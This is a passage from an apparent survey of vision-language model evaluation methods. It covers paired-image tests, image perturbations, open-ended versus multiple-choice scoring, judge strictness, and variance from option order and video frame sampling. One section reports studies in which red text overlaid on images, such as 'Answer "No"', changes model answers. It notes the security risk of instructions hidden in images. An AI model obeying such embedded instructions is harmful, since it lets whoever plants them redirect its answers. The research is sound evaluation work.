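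A model may also repeat its answer even though the photo affected it. The researchers compared the probabilities GPT-4o assigned to each answer for each photo, then adjusted the threshold between the two answers so that it had to give a different answer for each photo. Its pair accuracy rose from 65% to 94%, while guessing under this rule would score 50%. The photo had usually moved the probabilities in the right direction, but not far enough to overcome the model's bias toward one answer. The adjusted result is useful for diagnosis but isn't a fair score, because the adjustment uses the fact that the two correct answers differ.

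### VisualFLIP

*VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 687 image pairs in which one small edit changes the correct answer. The edit alters a count, an attribute such as a printed number, a position, or a visible rule such as the angle of a mirror. For 515 pairs, a program drew both images and calculated both answers. For the other 172, an image generator edited the image from an existing mathematics problem. People checked all the pairs by hand.

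The researchers sent the two images in separate calls at temperature 0 and measured pair accuracy and what they call the collapse rate. This rate covers only pairs in which the model got at least one image right:

collapse rate = pairs with at least one correct answer and the same answer to both images / pairs with at least one correct answer.

They tested 24 models in May 2026, including these eight:

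| Model | Single images | Both images | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.5% | 81.2% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 87.3% | 80.2% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.4% | 78.6% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 57.2% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63.0% | 45.3% | 27.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.8% | 41.6% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 49.3% | 25.0% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.7% | 9.2% | 53.0% |

The best models usually changed their answers when the decisive detail in the image changed. Qwen3-VL-32B answered correctly for about half of the individual images, but in more than half of the pairs where it got at least one image right, it gave the same answer for both.

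The collapse rate is hard to interpret without pair accuracy. A model that guesses at random among *n* options has a collapse rate of 2/(2*n* − 1). For four options this is 29%, which is close to GPT-5-mini's rate. Kimi K2.6 has the lowest rate in the study but solves fewer than half of the pairs, so its answers often changed to something wrong or were unreadable. An unreadable reply never counts as a repeated answer, so models whose replies are often cut off look better on this measure than they should.

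These rates probably overstate how often models would fail on an ordinary benchmark, because the researchers dropped pairs that were too easy. In a further test on counting and spatial items, collapse was most common after the smallest edits and became rarer as more of the decisive elements changed. Some failures may therefore come from missing a small detail rather than ignoring the image. Zhu and colleagues also warn that AI models helped filter and edit the items, which could favour related models.

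The two images should go to the model in separate conversations, so that its answer about the first isn't part of its input for the second. When the researchers showed the edited image as a follow-up in the same conversation, Qwen3.6-Plus's pair accuracy fell from 80.2% to 49.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's barely changed.

### Changes that should not matter

For the harmless-change test, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, made 27 variants of each image. Some of them can affect the evidence for certain questions:

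| Change | Settings | When it may not be harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift (8 variants) | 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels left or right; the strip pushed off one side reappears on the other | An object at the edge may be split in two |
| Border or crop (8) | Adds a black border of 4 to 16 pixels, or cuts the same amount from every side | Cropping can remove something at the edge |
| Shrinking (3) | To 90% of the original size, alone or with a black or white border that restores the size | Small print may become unreadable |
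| Rotation (2) | 30° either way, on a canvas large enough to keep the corners | Questions about direction or position in the frame |
| Text overlay (6) | Red text near the centre, such as *Answer "No"* | It can cover an object, and it adds an instruction |

Shifting an image by a few pixels can matter because it moves the objects relative to the vision encoder's fixed grid of patches, which changes the contents of almost every patch.

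On NaturalBench's questions, a single change altered 4% to 9% of the open models' answers on average, but many more images had at least one change that did so. The two commercial models answered questions on the first 560 images only:

| Model | Average over single changes | At least one of 27 changes |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 23% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 6% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 36% |
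| Phi-3.5-Vision | 7% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 93% |

GPT-4o's 93% comes almost entirely from the text overlays. At least one overlay changed its answer on 92% of images, while no other kind of change affected more than 19%. For every other kind, including rotation and slight shrinking, each change altered about 8% of its answers. Ordinary variation between runs may have caused many of these flips, which would help explain the similar rates. Only measuring how often GPT-4o's answers change when the same inputs are re-run could settle this.

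### Text overlays and instructions in the image

Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, separated the effect of covering part of an image from the effect of text written on it. They placed the same box on images from SEEDBench, a general multiple-choice benchmark, and left it empty, filled it with random characters, or wrote "Answer is" followed by the letter of an option the model had not chosen. Qwen3-VL-2B changed 4.3% of its answers with the empty box, 6.4% with random characters and 19.2% with the "Answer is" text.

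Most of the effect therefore came from the instruction. Rosenfeld and colleagues found a similar pattern in yes/no questions. When the correct answer was "yes", the overlay *Answer "No"* lowered accuracy from 73% to 52%, and *Answer "Yes"* raised it to 81%. Following overlaid instructions matters for security, because someone could hide instructions in an image, but it is a different problem from sensitivity to irrelevant pixels. An evaluator should report overlay results separately and leave them out of the harmless-change score.

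Rotation also needs care because it can change the correct answer to some questions, such as NaturalBench's question about whether a squirrel is climbing up. Rosenfeld and colleagues separated the questions that depend on orientation from those that don't. Rotation changed model answers more often for the questions that depend on orientation, as it should, but it also changed a considerable number of answers to the others.

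Wani and colleagues altered 100 images from another dataset without moving anything in them. Blurring changed 8.0% of answers and JPEG compression at quality 70 changed 7.4%, while adjusting brightness or contrast changed at most 1.8%. Moved objects therefore can't fully explain the flips, though strong blur can erase a detail needed to answer the question.

### Whether one flip among many overstates the problem

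Across all their changes, including the instruction overlays, Wani and colleagues found that 37.6% of SEEDBench images had at least one flip with Qwen3-VL-2B. This estimates the share of items whose answer some small change can overturn. As with option orders, that share can only grow as more variants are tested. A single change altered 7.9% of answers, which is the better measure of how likely one slightly different photo is to change an answer.

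The larger figure isn't just many small chances added together. Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed 7% of its answers per change in the study by Rosenfeld and colleagues. If flips were equally likely on every image and independent, 27 changes would produce at least one on

1 − 0.93²⁷ = 86%

of images. The actual share was 36%, so the flips were concentrated on certain images. On those, about one change in five altered the answer (27 × 0.07 / 0.36 ≈ 5 of the 27). Most items were completely stable and a minority were quite unstable, which neither figure shows alone.

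Counting an image as affected if any change flips its answer also distorts comparisons between kinds of change. For the same model, shifting affected 17% of images and plain shrinking only 8%, but each image was shifted eight ways and shrunk only once. On average, a single shift changed 6% of answers, compared with 8% for shrinking.

As with reordered options, answer changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out in the score. Over roughly 28,000 shifted images, Qwen3-VL-2B's answers changed from right to wrong 694 times and from wrong to right 618 times, so its accuracy fell by less than 0.3 points.

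### Larger models and newer models

Wani and colleagues found that larger models in a family were usually more accurate but not steadier:

| Model | Accuracy on SEEDBench | Images with at least one flip |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 33.0% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.9% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 61.7% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.4% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.0% | 47.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 53.0% | 67.1% |

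The model whose answers change least is also the least accurate, scoring not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its answers may be stable partly because it makes little use of the image, and it would score well for that on a test that makes only harmless changes to the image.

Leading commercial models still flip their answers, but they seem to do so less often than small open ones. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) made photos from M3CoT, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning, slightly lighter or darker. They report flip rates of 9.6% for GPT-5.5 and 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 47.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 62.4% for Gemma-3-12B. To build their own test sets, they searched variants of each image for one that changed the answer. Such a search would give higher flip rates than a single random exposure shift.

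In two open models, Jung and colleagues traced how a tiny difference can change the conclusion of a long answer. The replies to the two images are often identical until the model reaches a token where two continuations are almost equally probable. In one example, the model wrote "a new task" for one image and "another task" for the other, and its reasoning then led to different answers. At 93% of the tokens where replies diverged, the top two probabilities were less than 0.3 apart, compared with 12% of other tokens.

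### What shifts inside when the answer stays

A model can process an altered image differently and still give the same answer. Wani and colleagues measured how far the model's internal activations moved when the image was altered, as a percentage of the typical distance between two unrelated images. When Qwen3-VL-2B answered in its own words, the average movement was 4% for shifting the image, 9% for rotating it and 78% for the instruction overlay. About four fifths of the multiple-choice answers stayed the same under the overlay, so the changed answers are unlikely to account for all of this movement.

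It is less clear that the movement is a fault, because the overlay adds readable words to the picture and a model that reads them should represent the picture differently. The measure also picks up changes in how the model words its answer. In Gemma-3-4B, the overlay moved the activations by only 18% of the distance between unrelated images. For an evaluator who can see the model's probabilities, a small gap between the top two options is a simpler warning sign, as it was for reordering.

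### Marker styles and image compression

Some benchmarks draw markers on the image and ask about the marked points. In BLINK, a test of basic visual perception, one task marks two points and asks which is closer to the camera. Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, gave nine models this task and a similar one with 16 alternatives to the usual red circle, varying the colour, shape, size and label. The ranking on BLINK's depth task changed with the style:

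| Marker | InternVL3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 76.5% (joint 4th) | 77.6% (joint 2nd) |
| Square | 63.5% (8th) | 84.7% (2nd) |
| Larger label text | 77.6% (joint 3rd) | 76.5% (5th) |

All the scores are multiples of 1/85, so each answer is worth about 1.2 points. With larger label text, the small open model overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro because it got one more item right and Gemini got one fewer. That is not evidence that either model is better. With the square marker, InternVL3-8B got 11 fewer answers right, which is a more serious drop.

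Feng and colleagues therefore built a larger set of marked images and compared each style with the default on the same items. Every model showed a statistically significant difference for at least one style. But with 16 comparisons at the 5% level, a model unaffected by style would have at least one such result by chance about 56% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The size of the effects is stronger evidence. Smaller label text lowered Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by more than 10 points on one task and moved it from third place to sixth. However, marker style can also make a question harder to answer, because a large marker can cover the point the question asks about.

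The researchers also saved the images at JPEG qualities of 70, 80 and 90, where people can hardly see a difference. The ranking on BLINK's depth task changed considerably, while on MME, a more conventional benchmark, only one pair of models swapped places. With the usual marker, five of the nine models were within two correct answers of one another on the BLINK task, so a few changed answers would reorder them. The compression is still worth fixing at one setting, or avoiding with a lossless format, because evaluation software may compress images again without anyone noticing. Benchmark makers can also publish the clean images and the marker coordinates separately so that others can test several marker styles.

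### Running both tests on the same model

For five models, Zhu and colleagues compared VisualFLIP's decisive edits with edits of the same size in parts of the image that don't affect the answer:

| Model | Answer changed after a decisive edit | Answer changed after an irrelevant edit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 96% | 2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81% | 40% |
| GLM-4.6V | 77% | 18% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 20% |
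| Grok 4.3 | 76% | 25% |

GPT-5-mini changed its answer after 40% of the irrelevant edits, so many of its changes after decisive edits may be due to instability rather than the new evidence. This may explain why it looks slightly more responsive to the image than the three models below it when only the decisive edits are counted.

Applied to the umbrella item, the two tests have four possible outcomes:

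| | Answer changes | Answer stays "an umbrella" |
|---|---|---|
| **Decisive change:** the man now holds the newspaper over his head and the folded umbrella under his arm | Pass if the new answer is "a newspaper"; any other answer is wrong | Fail. The text guesser does this because it ignores the photo. The half-reader does it because it sees both objects and takes the one listed first. |
| **Harmless change:** the original photo moves four pixels to the left | Fail, unless the answer changes just as often when the identical photo is run again, as it does for the noisy reader | Pass, but the text guesser passes too |

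## Comparing multiple-choice scores with answers given without options

A model can respond correctly to changes in the image and still get part of its score from having the answer options. In open-ended evaluation, the model answers the same question in its own words, without options, and a program, a person or another model marks the reply. Scores usually fall, often by 20 points or more. The size of the fall depends on how much the options helped and how strict the marking is.

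### What the options add

A model that receives the umbrella photo without options has to name the object over the man's head, while a model given four options only has to choose the one that fits best. It can rule out the suitcase and the guitar, then check the photo for an umbrella or a newspaper. The options also show how detailed the answer should be, so "an umbrella" is enough.

Answer options can change what a model reports seeing. In an example from *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model was asked about a painting. When egg tempera was an option, the model described the matte finish and delicate colours as typical of egg tempera. When "none of the above" replaced that option, it described the same painting as typical of oil paint. *VideoEval-Pro* (Ma, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly chose "ox cart" for a vehicle in a video,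 but answered "That's a horse" when it was given no options.

Some of the help is plain luck. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, add the lucky guesses expected among *n* options to a model's open-ended score *F*, subtract the total from its actual multiple-choice score *M*, and call the remainder exploitation:

*E* = *M* − [*F* + (1 − *F*)/*n*].

The name is too narrow, because *E* also rises when strict marking lowers *F*, or when a model recognises an answer it could not have produced itself.

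The options can even give away the answer on their own. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model on option lists from MMMU-Pro, without the questions or images. The model picked the correct option from 51% of the held-out lists, far above chance. This figure may be too high, because they pooled the two versions of the benchmark, which share questions. If they split the pool at random, many of the test lists were also in the training data.

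### Which questions survive without their options

Deleting the options often ruins the question. Liu, Li and colleagues used a language model to check the 900 questions in the MMMU validation set, and only 44.1% still made sense and had a single correct answer. The others failed for four main reasons:

- The question refers to the options, as in "Which of the following…".
- It is an unfinished sentence, such as "The letter E in the diagram represents…".
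- It asks for an opinion.
- It has several correct answers, of which the list happened to contain one.

To keep more of the questions, they developed ReVeL, which has a language model rewrite each one so that a program can check the answer where possible. This is how it divided up MMMU:

| Type of answer | Share of MMMU | Rewriting | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 31.3% | Specifies the unit and format | Program |
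| Keyword | 33.5% | Lists accepted variants, such as "BMW" and "Bayerische Motoren Werke" | Program |
| True or false | 18.2% | Turns each option into a statement to judge | Program |
| Short free answer | 17.0% | Asks, for example, what position Goya held when he painted a work | Model judge |

On a sample of 600 replies from four benchmarks, this mixed marking was right 98.5% of the time, compared with 97.3% for a model judge alone. The judge alone did slightly better on the MMMU replies, so the main advantages of mixed marking are lower cost and reproducible marks.

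Every model scored lower on the rewritten questions:

| Model | MMMU with options | MMMU rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.2% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 75.2% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.7% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.6% | 57.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 60.0% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.9% | 31.9% |

For GPT-5, lucky guesses could explain about 9 of the 20 points, given MMMU's chance accuracy of 22.1%. The true-or-false questions, which still include every option, account for some of the rest. A model that judges each of four statements correctly 90% of the time gets all four right only 66% of the time. Models also tended to mark too many statements as true. In a similar conversion of MMMU-Pro, 72% of GPT-5's wrong answers marked more than one option as true.

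The format also affects the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash trails GPT-5 mini by 5.6 points with options but leads it by 2.2 points without them. That lead is only about 20 questions, but the disappearance of the 5.6-point deficit suggests that GPT-5 mini got more help from the options or from the way they were marked.

Training on multiple-choice questions can raise a model's multiple-choice score while lowering its score without options. When Liu, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on multiple-choice questions, its MMMU score rose from 51.6% to 56.4%, but its open-ended score on the questions that can be answered without options fell from 21.4% to 17.1%.

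*DatBench* (DatologyAI, 2026) found an even larger drop on AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams. Removing the options cut the average accuracy of 27 models with up to about 10 billion parameters from 77.6% to 40.5%. The researchers write that models scoring above 80% with options lost less, but the strongest one still lost nearly 35 points, close to the average loss of 37. They kept "which of the following" questions in multiple-choice form and scored them with circular evaluation.

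For VideoEval-Pro, Ma and colleagues removed the options from questions in four video benchmarks, including Video-MME. They dropped questions with long options, questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash judged unanswerable without the options, and questions that it answered correctly from a single frame in both formats. This left 1,289 questions, on which GPT-4.1 scored 64.0% with options and 40.8% without. The single-frame filter inflated this kind of gap somewhat, because it removed only questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash got right in both formats.

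### Strict and lenient judges

When the umbrella question is asked without options, a judge has to decide whether "a brolly", "a black umbrella" and "something to keep the rain off" each count as correct.

A judge model marks free answers much more accurately when it is given the reference answer. Chandak and colleagues tested this on MATH, a text benchmark where a program can check free answers. They measured agreement with the program's marks using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A large model, DeepSeek-V3, reached 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the reference. Multiple-choice results reached only 0.26, but that comparison is less direct because the model being tested answered the question again with the options in view.

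Judges can also agree on visual questions if the answer is specific enough. In *DiffSpot* (2026), which asks models to find small differences between web pages, three judges marked 13 models' answers to 4,400 cases. The judges' average scores differed by at most 1.6 points, and all three ranked the models in the same order.

Answers about videos are often less specific. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini rate the same free-form answers from 0 to 100 against the text of the correct option, and counted ratings of 80 or more as correct. The accuracy figures based on the two models' ratings differed by up to 11.9 points. Neither model was always stricter, so subtracting a constant would not correct the difference.

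The cut-off mattered even more. Averaged over all systems, benchmarks and judges, the multiple-choice score was higher than the open-ended score by 13 points with a cut-off of 50, 29 with 80 and 42 with 90. The researchers chose 80 in advance because their instructions to the judges describe that score as "mostly correct". This is a reasonable choice, but a cut-off of 50 would have produced less than half the gap from the same answers.

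### Six video benchmarks with parts of the input withheld

Piercy and colleagues tested Gemini 3.6 Flash, a model that receives the video directly, and three agents. The agents search a video over several steps, for example by looking up captions or inspecting frames, before they answer. Deep Video Discovery (DVD) and Active Video Perception (AVP) have public code, while Gaia is proprietary.

These are the results for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The two figures under "No options" come from Claude and GPT-5.4-mini as judges, in that order:

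| Benchmark | Chance | No video | No question or options | No options | Free answer matched to an option | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0% | 40.3% | 20.5% | 63.2% / 54.0% | 77.1% | 86.7% |
| EgoSchema | 20.0% | 47.6% | 19.6% | 22.6% / 30.2% | 73.9% | 80.6% |
| LVBench | 25.0% | 40.4% | 24.4% | 63.8% / 56.0% | 67.7% | 84.1% |
| Q-Bench-Video | 37.3% | 49.4% | 37.7% | 64.2% / 60.3% | 66.2% | 74.7% |
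| Perception Test | 31.6% | 37.8% | 29.1% | 65.6% / 64.5% | 69.8% | 82.6% |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8% | 26.7% | 12.4% | 43.6% / 38.0% | 49.3% | 68.2% |

Blind accuracy is above chance on every benchmark. In the column without the question, the model also lost the options and had to guess a letter from the video. The near-chance scores in that column therefore don't measure what the question contributes, though they do rule out a useful preference for certain letters. Shuffling the options or labelling them with numbers changed no score by more than 1.3 points, though a larger share of individual answers may have changed.

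For the matched score, the model first answered without options. A language model that could not see the video then picked the option closest in meaning to that answer, or no option if none matched. If options only made answers easier to mark, this score would equal the multiple-choice score.

On EgoSchema, matching reduces the gap between multiple-choice and free-answer scores to 6.7 points, from 58.0 or 50.4 depending on the judge. EgoSchema asks for summaries of what someone does in a video, and its options are whole sentences. One correct option says that the person uses a clay mould to shape clay into bricks. A free answer about pressing wet clay into a wooden frame might be true and still lose marks for leaving out the bricks. The matcher would probably accept it, because the other options mention a hoe, bare hands, a wheel and a kiln.

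The matched score is therefore more lenient than a judge, and sometimes too lenient, because a vague answer gets full credit if it is closer to the correct option than to any distractor. It would be wrong to conclude that Gemini understood 73.9% of these videos, or to conclude from the raw gap that it earned more than half of its multiple-choice marks by exploiting the options.

On LVBench, by contrast, matching answers to the options raises the score only from 63.8% or 56.0% to 67.7%, still 16.4 points below the multiple-choice score. Wording is unlikely to explain most of this gap, although the matcher found no suitable option for 12.6% of the answers, and these all counted as wrong. Choosing randomly among the four options for those answers would have added about 3 points.

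A raw gap therefore can't be compared across benchmarks without knowing how specific their answers are.

### Reasoning before or after the options appear

Since some points remain after matching, the next question is when the options help. Raman and colleagues studied this with 27 language models on 15 text benchmarks. They compared five ways of asking, including giving no options, giving them before the model reasons, and giving them only after it has reasoned.

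Models above about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they answered in free text. One possible explanation is that a model works out an approximate answer and then picks the nearest option, which happened in about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right only with options. Strict marking may have widened the gap, since the grading program rejected a numerical answer if any digit the model gave was wrong.

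For models without built-in reasoning, the researchers could let the model reason first, then show it the options and allow only a single letter as the reply. They found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text performance when models answered this way. The method works less well for reasoning models, which start reasoning again as soon as they see the options.

### Option-delayed replay

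Piercy and colleagues extended the idea to agents that search videos. An agent that sees "ox cart" in the list can go looking for an ox, so the options might help it find evidence as well as choose an answer. Their method, option-delayed replay, separates the two:

1. The agent receives the video and the question without options.
2. It searches as usual, while software saves every message and tool result.
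3. It finishes the search and gives a free answer.
4. The software restores the saved record up to a chosen step and adds the options to the question.
5. If that step is the last one, the agent can't search any further and must choose an option. If it is halfway through, the agent continues searching with the options in view.
6. A program compares the chosen letter with the key, so no judge is needed.

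Each cell below gives the ordinary multiple-choice score, followed by the score when the options appeared only at the last step:

| Benchmark | Gaia | DVD | AVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 85.5% → 85.5% | 81.2% → 81.3% | 83.1% → 82.3% |
| EgoSchema | 81.0% → 80.8% | 73.8% → 75.0% | 71.8% → 69.6% |
| LVBench | 82.3% → 79.2% | 73.7% → 70.3% | 76.3% → 77.6% |
| Q-Bench-Video | 68.3% → 65.6% | 60.9% → 57.9% | 77.7% → 76.4% |
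| Perception Test | 80.6% → 78.9% | 69.8% → 68.9% | 78.2% → 77.1% |
| Video-MME v2 | 67.8% → 66.6% | 45.0% → 44.7% | 59.4% → 58.1% |

The scores never fall by more than 3.4 points. This is good evidence against the claim that options help these agents mainly by guiding the search, because the agents searched without seeing the options. In a control, the researchers resumed the saved searches without showing the options, and accuracy did not change systematically, so resuming doesn't explain the result.

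Options seem to help the search a little on some benchmarks. On LVBench, Gaia lost 3.2 points and DVD lost 3.4 when they searched without the options, and the 95% confidence intervals for both losses exclude zero. After seeing the options halfway through, the agent searched captions in 10.1% of its next actions instead of 4.0%, and inspected frames in 70.2% instead of 76.2%. It did not stop earlier or move to other parts of the video.

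The last-step score is almost always higher than the matched score, although both follow the same search. On NExT-QA, Gaia's free answers matched the correct option 78.4% of the time, compared with 85.5% when it chose an option itself. An agent choosing an option itself has all the evidence it gathered, including details it left out of its free answer. It can also reconsider that evidence with the options in view, or eliminate options by their wording. Gaia scored 42.2% on NExT-QA without any video. Option-delayed replay ensures that the options don't influence the search, but not that the final choice is based on what the search found.

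Piercy and colleagues also report that last-step replay closed 79% to 100% of Gaia's gap between open-ended and multiple-choice scores, using a judges' cut-off of 80. With a cut-off of 50, the range is 33% to 100%. The table's comparison with ordinary multiple choice doesn't depend on a cut-off because it involves no judge.

### The corrected LVBench answers

Wrong answer keys can distort scores in either format. Piercy and colleagues therefore had an outside company recheck all 1,549 LVBench questions. Its 34 annotators wrote free-form answers and marked the relevant part of the video before they saw the existing key. They excluded 19 questions as unanswerable and changed the correct answer on 313 of the other 1,530, or 20.5%. One question had listed "RACE TO RESCUE" as two separate options and counted only the second as correct.

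Of the 313 changes, the annotators chose a different original option in 94 cases (6.1% of all questions) and rewrote the text of the answer in the other 219, so the changes don't mean that a fifth of the old keys pointed to the wrong option. If every change had turned a wrong mark into a right one, a perfect model would have scored 79.5% under the old keys. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 84.1% under those keys, and the corrections raised its score only to 84.9%.

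Gaia gained more, rising from 82.2% to 86.3% on the answerable questions and overtaking Gemini. All three researchers are affiliated with the company OnDeck AI, which also hosts the corrected answers. They describe Gaia as proprietary and withhold its design, so they appear to have a commercial interest in how it performs. They say the corrections are not evidence about which system is better, and others can check the corrected answers, which are public. The replay results are more convincing because DVD and AVP show much the same pattern.

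The corrections also slightly weaken the replay result. Under the new keys, Gaia's last-step score on LVBench is 80.9%, which is 5.3 points below its ordinary multiple-choice score, up from a gap of 3.1 points. Seeing the options may therefore have guided its search more than it appeared to under the original keys.

### Choosing a format

Zhang and colleagues argue for converting open-ended questions into multiple choice because model judges change between versions. On three visual benchmarks, their multiple-choice scores had correlations of 0.71 to 0.97 with scores from a model judge, compared with at most 0.19 for exact text matching. This supports multiple choice as an easy way to rank models that differ widely in ability, but not as a measure of how often a model can answer without being given options.

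A sensible rule is to follow the intended use first, and then the kind of answer:

| Situation | Format |
|---|---|
| Users will give the model a fixed list, such as land types for satellite images | Multiple choice |
| Users will ask freely, and the answer is a number, name or short phrase | No options, marked by a program |
| Users will ask freely, and the answer is definite but people could word it in many ways | No options, marked by two model judges with the reference answer, and a sample checked by hand |
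| The question depends on its options or has several correct answers | Multiple choice with circular evaluation, or a rewritten question |
| An agent searches for evidence before it answers a multiple-choice question | Options shown only at the last step |

Rewritten questions need checking too. In *Tinted Frames* (2026), which converts visual questions between open-ended, yes/no and multiple-choice forms, annotators check that the correct option is clearly the best one, because a language model can accidentally write several plausible answers.

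An evaluator who reports scores for both formats should use the same questions for each. Otherwise, removing the questions that don't work without options can change the score as much as removing the options does.

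## Repeating the measurement and deciding whether one model beats another

Once the items, the prompt and the scoring rule are fixed, an evaluator can ask how far the score would move if someone measured it again. At least five things can differ the second time, and an identical re-run reveals only some of them:

| Source of variation | What differs | Does an identical re-run reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
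| Sample of items | Another 500 questions of the same kind would be easier or harder | No |
| Random decoding | The model draws some tokens by chance | Yes |
| Hardware and software | Tiny numerical differences tip close decisions | Only if the machine or its state differs |
| Option order | The same contents stand beside other letters | No |
| Frame selection in video | The model receives other moments of the same clip | No |

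Setting the temperature to 0 removes random decoding, but some services do not allow it. Paruchuri and colleagues had to omit the setting for Anthropic's and OpenAI's reasoning models because the services rejected it.

### Ten orders of the same video questions

The fullest study of these sources for video is *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* (October 2026), in which Zhu and colleagues gave three open models 500 questions from each of EgoSchema, Video-MME and MVBench, a set of mostly short clips. Each question appeared in the same ten option orders for every model. The table gives the flip rates, with the gap between the highest and lowest of the ten scores in brackets:

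| Model | EgoSchema | MVBench | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.8% (5.8 points) | 66.4% (4.6) | 47.8% (2.6) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.8% (3.2) | 58.2% (4.0) | 51.8% (3.8) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 61.6% (5.4) | 54.8% (4.0) | 51.6% (2.2) |

Overall, 54.0% of items flipped, but the scores moved little because gains and losses mostly cancelled out. In the last cell, InternVL2.5 changed its answer on 258 of the 500 Video-MME items, but its best and worst scores differed by only 11 items. Even if each of those 258 items independently had a 50% chance of being right, the standard deviation of the score would be √(258 × 0.25) ≈ 8 items, or 1.6 points. Changes from one wrong answer to another don't affect the score.

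Of the answers that were correct under one order, 39.2% were wrong under at least one of the other nine. Only 9.3% of the correct answers differed from the model's most common answer across all ten orders. So in most of the cases where a correct answer became wrong under another order, the model's most common answer was still correct. A single order could still mislead someone comparing models. On both MVBench and Video-MME, one of the ten orders reversed the ranking of InternVL2.5 and Qwen3-VL that the other nine gave.

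Random noise can't explain these flips. Some MVBench items have only three options, which allow six orders, so some of the ten orders tested were repeats. All 2,952 repeated prompts produced the same answer. Results did vary slightly between separate runs. When the researchers ran all ten orders again, the most common answer changed on 3.67% of items for Qwen2.5-VL, 2.34% for Qwen3-VL and none for InternVL2.5. They attribute the changes to the graphics processors. Individual answers can change without changing the most common one, so single answers from the two Qwen models could change more often between runs than these figures show.

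Two models flipped on the same items 1.1 to 1.5 times as often as they would if their flips were independent, which suggests that some items are ambiguous or hard for both. Removing the video raised Qwen3-VL's flip rate from 50.3% to 79.9%, so the video had kept many of its answers from flipping.

### Which frames the model receives

A benchmark usually states how many frames of a video it gives the model, and often that they are evenly spaced. That leaves open where the first frame falls, which Zhu and colleagues call the phase. For *b* frames, numbered from *i* = 0 to *b* − 1, the times are

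time of frame *i* = (*i* + phase) × length of video / *b*,

where the phase is between 0 and 1.

The description "eight frames, evenly spaced" can refer to different sets of frames from the same 80-second clip. With a phase of 0, the frames fall at 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 70 seconds. With a phase of one half, they fall at 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 75 seconds. If the man at the bus stop lowers his umbrella and holds the newspaper over his head from second 23 to second 27, only the second set contains a frame of this.

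The researchers tested phases of 0, one third and two thirds on about 200 questions per benchmark, using the same ten option orders each time. They compared the most common answer at each phase, so that option order would interfere less:

| Model | Answer differs between two phases | Answer changes at least once over three phases | Re-run floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.1% | 28.5% | 3.67% |
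| Qwen3-VL-8B | 18.7% | 26.9% | 2.34% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 15.6% | 22.9% | 0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 15.2% | 22.2% | Not measured |

Shifting the phase changes about one answer in five for the Qwen models and slightly fewer for the others, while accuracy moves by less than two points. Adding frames reduces these changes only slowly. Going from 4 to 32 frames lowered Qwen2.5-VL's disagreement between two phases from 34.7% to 22.1% on Video-MME and from 24.0% to 12.4% on EgoSchema.

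Evaluation programs already differ in how they pick evenly spaced frames. Of four methods in use, two differ only by half a step, yet switching between them changed 23.6% of Qwen2.5-VL's answers while its score moved by 0.7 points. Two laboratories could therefore get almost the same score and still disagree on nearly a quarter of the questions.

However, two random selections of eight frames disagreed on 24.2% of answers, slightly more than two phases did, so the phase has no special effect on the model. The most common answer is also unstable. When the researchers split the ten orders into two groups of five at the same phase, the groups' most common answers disagreed on about 19% of items. Using a different phase for each group raised this to between 25% and 28%. The phase clearly adds disagreement, but comparing it only with the re-run floor makes the answers look more stable than they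 were before the phase changed.

The choice of phase can change the gap between two models by a few points. Qwen3-VL led Qwen2.5-VL by 4.0, 6.1 or 6.7 points, depending on the phase. A two-point lead measured under one unreported phase would be much less secure.

### Averaging over phases

Stating the phase lets others reproduce a score, but the phase remains an arbitrary choice. Zhu and colleagues therefore propose PhaseFusion, which runs the model once at each of the three phases and averages the probabilities:

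fused score(option) = [*P*₀(option) + *P*₁⸝₃(option) + *P*₂⸝₃(option)] / 3.

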